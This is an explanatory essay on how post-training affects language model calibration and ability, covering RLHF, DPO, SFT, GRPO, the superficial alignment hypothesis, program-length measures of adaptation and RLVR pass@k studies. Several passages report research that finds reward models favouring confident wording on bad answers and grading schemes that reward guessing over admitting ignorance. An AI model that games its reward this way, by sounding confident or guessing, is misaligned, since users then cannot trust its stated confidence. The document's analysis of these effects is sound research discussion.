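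Another commenter objected that the account doesn't explain why GPT-4's probabilities were much more accurate between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. Part of the answer may be that the questions had four options. Exaggerating the differences between options changes nothing if all four start at 25%, and the distortion grows as an option's probability moves away from 25%. Suppose a temperature of 2.5 would undo the effect of training, and the other three options always shared the remaining probability equally. Options the model gave 20% would then be right 23% of the time, while options it gave 80% would be right only 47% of the time. If one other option held most of the remaining probability, the errors in the two ranges would be closer in size, so this may not explain the whole pattern.

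### Human preferences and confident wording

The grader is usually the reward model, which is also trained with log loss, so the difference between two responses' rewards should reflect how many people prefer one to the other. If 70% prefer the first, the ideal difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.2, a model that started out producing both responses equally often would end up producing the first 98.6% of the time.

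In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse, meaning that the model favours a response more strongly than the share of people who prefer it would warrant. They argue that this carries over to exam questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct. The collapse follows from the same formula as before, but its spread from conversations to exam answers is less certain, because the overconfidence they observed in aligned models could have other causes.

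Reward models may also give higher rewards to confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when the response was bad. When the researchers took two different responses and added the high score to the worse one and the low score to the better one, the worse response received the higher reward much more often than it did without confidence scores.

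To test whether this bias causes overconfidence, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good responses and to low confidence on bad ones. With Llama3-8B, PPO using the corrected reward model gave an ECE 6.44 points lower than standard PPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Adding prompts that asked for a confidence score while keeping the old reward model worked less well. The comparison is good evidence that the reward model was part of the cause. But the experiment measured stated confidence, and GPT-4 didn't state its confidence in OpenAI's test, so a bias toward confident wording can explain that plot only indirectly.

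*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common grading schemes reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, guessing would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The common schemes can explain why models answer when they should admit ignorance. But OpenAI's test had no "I don't know" option, so this argument also doesn't directly explain the shape of the probabilities there.

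### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues conclude from the theory that, in general, SFT promotes calibration because it uses log loss, while reinforcement learning and DPO harm it. In their account, reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any response that does slightly better than expected, until the model is almost certain to produce it. DPO doesn't match probabilities to frequencies either.

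They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same data from seven benchmarks, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They didn't run PPO, although their rule covers it. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

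| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly improved calibration. GRPO and DPO reduced ECE slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, since it narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. The results mostly fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with GRPO while ECE fell by 2.8, and by 3.1 points with DPO while ECE fell by 4.6. Still, the experiment shows only that these methods failed to fix a model that was already overconfident, not that they damage a well-calibrated one.

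The rule is also too broad about SFT, which generally worsened calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Log loss fits the model to whatever data it trains on, and the studies used different data. Zhu's team used general instructions and conversations, while Xie's used the benchmark tasks and questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The choice of data probably matters more than whether a stage is called SFT or reinforcement learning.

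The source of the training solutions also affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K's original solutions, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they trained it on correct solutions it had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

### What repairs reveal about the cause

Some fixes for overconfidence reveal more about its cause than others. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on questions with known answers and reduced their ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. Such training teaches the model new probabilities, so it could correct overconfidence from almost any cause. Adjusting the temperature is more informative because it can only make the existing probabilities more or less extreme.

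Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, chose the temperature without using any correct answers. Their method, DACA, adjusts the post-trained model's temperature until its option probabilities resemble the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same option. On other questions, the base model's low confidence in the post-trained model's choice can make the method flatten the probabilities far too much. With four options, if the base model gives that choice a probability below 25%, the best-fitting temperature for the question is infinite.

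DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.68% to 8.60%, using a separate temperature for each subject. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses correct answers, reduced it to 9.75%. Adjusting the temperature can therefore remove nearly two-thirds of the model's calibration error. DACA also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99%, with Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model. Gemma isn't GPT-4o's base model, so the improvement doesn't prove that DACA recovered the probabilities GPT-4o had before post-training.

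In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, the same team (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer. When the two versions chose the same answer, their option probabilities stayed close through most of the network, and the main difference was that the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. Post-training had changed how the model reached those answers as well as how confident it was, which is a reason to treat agreement and disagreement differently.

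Even so, a single temperature fitted to correct answers reduced ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of these models' average calibration error therefore came from overconfidence, and the models still contained the information needed for better probabilities. But adjusting the temperature can't restore an answer that post-training has changed, so good calibration afterward doesn't mean that the model has regained its old abilities.

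The damage can still affect systems that rely on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built one that looks up a document whenever confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Before their SFT repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to zero or one. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

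Developers could instead change the reward. Suppose a model gives an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, and states a confidence *s*. It earns one point if it is right, minus the squared difference between *s* and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2\right]$$

The expected reward is highest when *s* equals *p*, where it is *p*<sup>2</sup>, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, like log loss, but here it applies to stated confidence.

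Training can miss this optimum even when the reward is well designed, as Qwen3-14B's nearly constant stated confidence showed. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model produces, and a model that almost always states the same high confidence produces few examples of lower confidence to reward.

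## How little it takes to adapt a base model

If post-training mainly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, a little further training, or even a well-written prompt, should turn a base model into a useful assistant. Researchers were testing this idea within weeks of OpenAI's report on GPT-4. GPT-4's equal exam scores before and after RLHF are also relevant to it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

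*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base model already produces the right fact and post-training puts it in a more useful form. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about executive orders, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

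In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that this is true of alignment in general and called the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They reasoned that if it is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

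Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no clear preference in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. This is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a strong base model to write answers people like. It is weaker evidence about what the model knows, because the workers judged which answer was better and didn't check answers against a key.

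*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) adapts base models without any training. Its method, URIAL, puts a description of the assistant's role and three example exchanges before the user's question, using 1,011 tokens. OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version. The open models also did poorly on coding and mathematics, where Lin and colleagues think tuning may still be necessary.

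"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B-chat and its base model on responses written by the chat model. Given the same preceding text, the chat model's next token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest changes were in words such as "However" and "Thank", and in apologies and warnings.

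These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had started, and once a response begins with "Sorry", a base model will probably finish the refusal. In a 300-token response, 7.8% is about 23 tokens that the base model would rarely have chosen, and any of them could change the rest of the response.

### What GPT-4's exam scores add

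GPT-4's exam result looks like the same finding in a stronger model. If RLHF had taught GPT-4 much new knowledge or reasoning, its scores should have risen, but the base model did equally well when given solved examples in the prompt. In one respect this is better evidence than the early experiments on LIMA and URIAL, because OpenAI marked the exams against answer keys.

The solved examples in the prompt did part of what post-training does, so comparing the base and RLHF models shows only that, on these exams, solved examples can draw out abilities that RLHF would make available without them. OpenAI didn't publish scores without the examples, which would most easily show a difference in the form of the models' answers.

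The equal scores are also weak evidence about what post-training could add. RLHF rewarded GPT-4 for responses people preferred, and OpenAI had no evident reason to use it to teach chemistry or law. Scores in those subjects could therefore stay the same after RLHF even if other training would raise them.

The material used in pretraining and post-training also overlaps. OpenAI mixed practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, into GPT-4's training. It probably did this during pretraining, so the base model would already have trained on some of the kinds of problems that other developers leave until post-training.

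Finally, the result comes from multiple-choice exams, which don't test whether a model can write a working program or keep a long project on track.

### Tasks where more training keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of recall. Scores followed a power law:

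$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If *b* were 5, the factor would be about 1.6, enough to raise a score from 30% to 48%. Performance didn't level off after a handful of examples, though it must eventually, since no score can pass 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting mistakes fell quickly with the first 100 training examples and then leveled off. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew, so the hypothesis described formatting well but reasoning badly.

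They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. This weakens the evidence from LIMA and URIAL, which relied on preferences or grades. Human judges may be more careful, although Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their crowd workers almost as often as the workers agreed with one another.

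Another experiment tested Llama-3-8B on multi-step questions about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. With a description of the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly. A version first trained on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly. This training made the model much better at using information in the prompt, even though it included nothing about the new events.

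*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It adapted only the last layer of a base model, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. That was enough to make the model safer and less toxic, but it still trailed the fully aligned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

None of this shows that RLHF itself teaches reasoning, because Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Lambert describes preference training, which includes RLHF, as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in capability. He says that reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check raises performance in those areas.

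### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes partly from vague terms. As they read Raghavendra and Lambert, both assume that if a model already has an ability, its performance should level off after very little training. On many tasks it doesn't, so both call the hypothesis incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply with a definition that has the target score built in:

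$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The complexity of task *T* at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches that score when it can use those weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model. A model can be easy to adapt to a score of 70% and hard to adapt to 80%, so scores that keep rising with more data no longer contradict the hypothesis.

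Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and used the length of the shortest one they found as an upper limit. Some contained a prompt, some contained training data and the code to fine-tune on it, and others contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers didn't count standard software libraries, and they measured prompts and training data after compressing them with the model itself. Measuring program length puts LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt on the same scale.

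With no adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. If that program contained a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, its code took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only 654. Gaining another six points, to reach 78.4%, took a program nearly 300 times as large, at 151 kilobytes, which is the size of a single image. Much larger programs hardly improved on that score.

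Other base models needed far more adaptation to reach their best scores. IFEval, in the table, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Base model | Task | Best score found | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach, shortening the program needed by several orders of magnitude.

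The largest figure probably overstates this effect. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 6 gigabytes, so the 6.2-gigabyte program evidently stores a complete new set of weights. In principle, a program could instead store the training data and repeat the training. The researchers put their largest dataset at about 4 megabytes after compression.

Besides shortening programs, post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the researchers tried brought the base model up to those higher scores. One reason may be that the developers included training data for both benchmarks in post-training. The researchers acknowledge that this could also explain part of the drop in program length.

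In tests, adapting only the last layer produced neither short programs nor high scores. A base model's failure under that method therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

A harder problem is that program length does not measure computing time. The rules of Go fit in a few kilobytes, and a short program can learn to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone if it runs for long enough. Few people would call that skill superficial. By this measure, a short program that generated mathematics problems, checked the answers and trained a model for months would also count as a small adaptation, however much the model learned.

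### GPT-4's exam prompt as a program

We illustrate this with our own estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI published one of its exam prompts, which contains five solved art history questions with explanations and is about 6,000 characters (6 kilobytes) long. If GPT-4 can compress English to roughly one bit per character, the prompt would shrink to about 6,000 bits. Adding the 3,704 bits of code that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count for a prompt program gives about 9,700 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

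With prompts of this kind, GPT-4's base and RLHF models had nearly the same average exam score. With prompts of the same length, the smaller open base models still performed well below their best. Either GPT-4's base model was easier to adapt, or its task was easier because multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers.

Any advantage that RLHF gave GPT-4 would be more likely to appear when the base model gets less help, such as a prompt with no solved examples. The nearest evidence is from Nori and colleagues, whose base model stayed ahead of the RLHF model on medical questions without examples. But their code restricted the base model's output to valid answer letters, so it still had help with the format.

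### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The GPT-4 finding doesn't directly apply to this method, because RLHF left GPT-4's exam average unchanged, whereas RLVR often raises the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

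Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
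|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training made correct answers to 60 problems much more likely, but it didn't make any new problems solvable, and the trained model can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that standard RLVR often improved first-attempt scores but did not expand the range of problems solved with many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. One cause is that the model learns only from correct answers it happens to produce. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, it has about a 0.16% chance of earning any reward. It therefore learns almost nothing from the hardest problems, where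 it most needs new methods. The 2026 paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR can build long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked by improving the short steps it could already do. It cites experiments in which many-attempt scores rose substantially after training. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 3,125 attempts on average, and has only a 3% chance of solving it within 100. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem on its first attempt 59% of the time.

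In this example, training only made existing steps more likely, yet it made a practically unsolvable problem solvable. Making an answer likely therefore differs in degree from making it possible. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so "possible" has to mean possible within a certain number of attempts. Even the idealized reward formula, which can only reweight existing responses, would raise a solution's probability from 1 in 3,125 to 88% with a one-point reward and β at 0.1.

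Allowing a base model very many attempts at each question can also make it look more capable than it is. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. A user who can't check the answers gains little from a model that is right once in a hundred attempts.

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, makes the strongest claim for pretraining, which is that no amount of post-training can draw out a capability that pretraining didn't provide. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Gemini model raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half of the answers in the training set were wrong, which suggests the model learned a way of working more than mathematical facts. Yang concludes that the ability was already in the pretrained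 weights.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so its abilities before the experiment didn't come from pretraining alone. The gain was seven more problems out of 30. More training also appears to have helped, since a model in Yang's comparison that was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6%.
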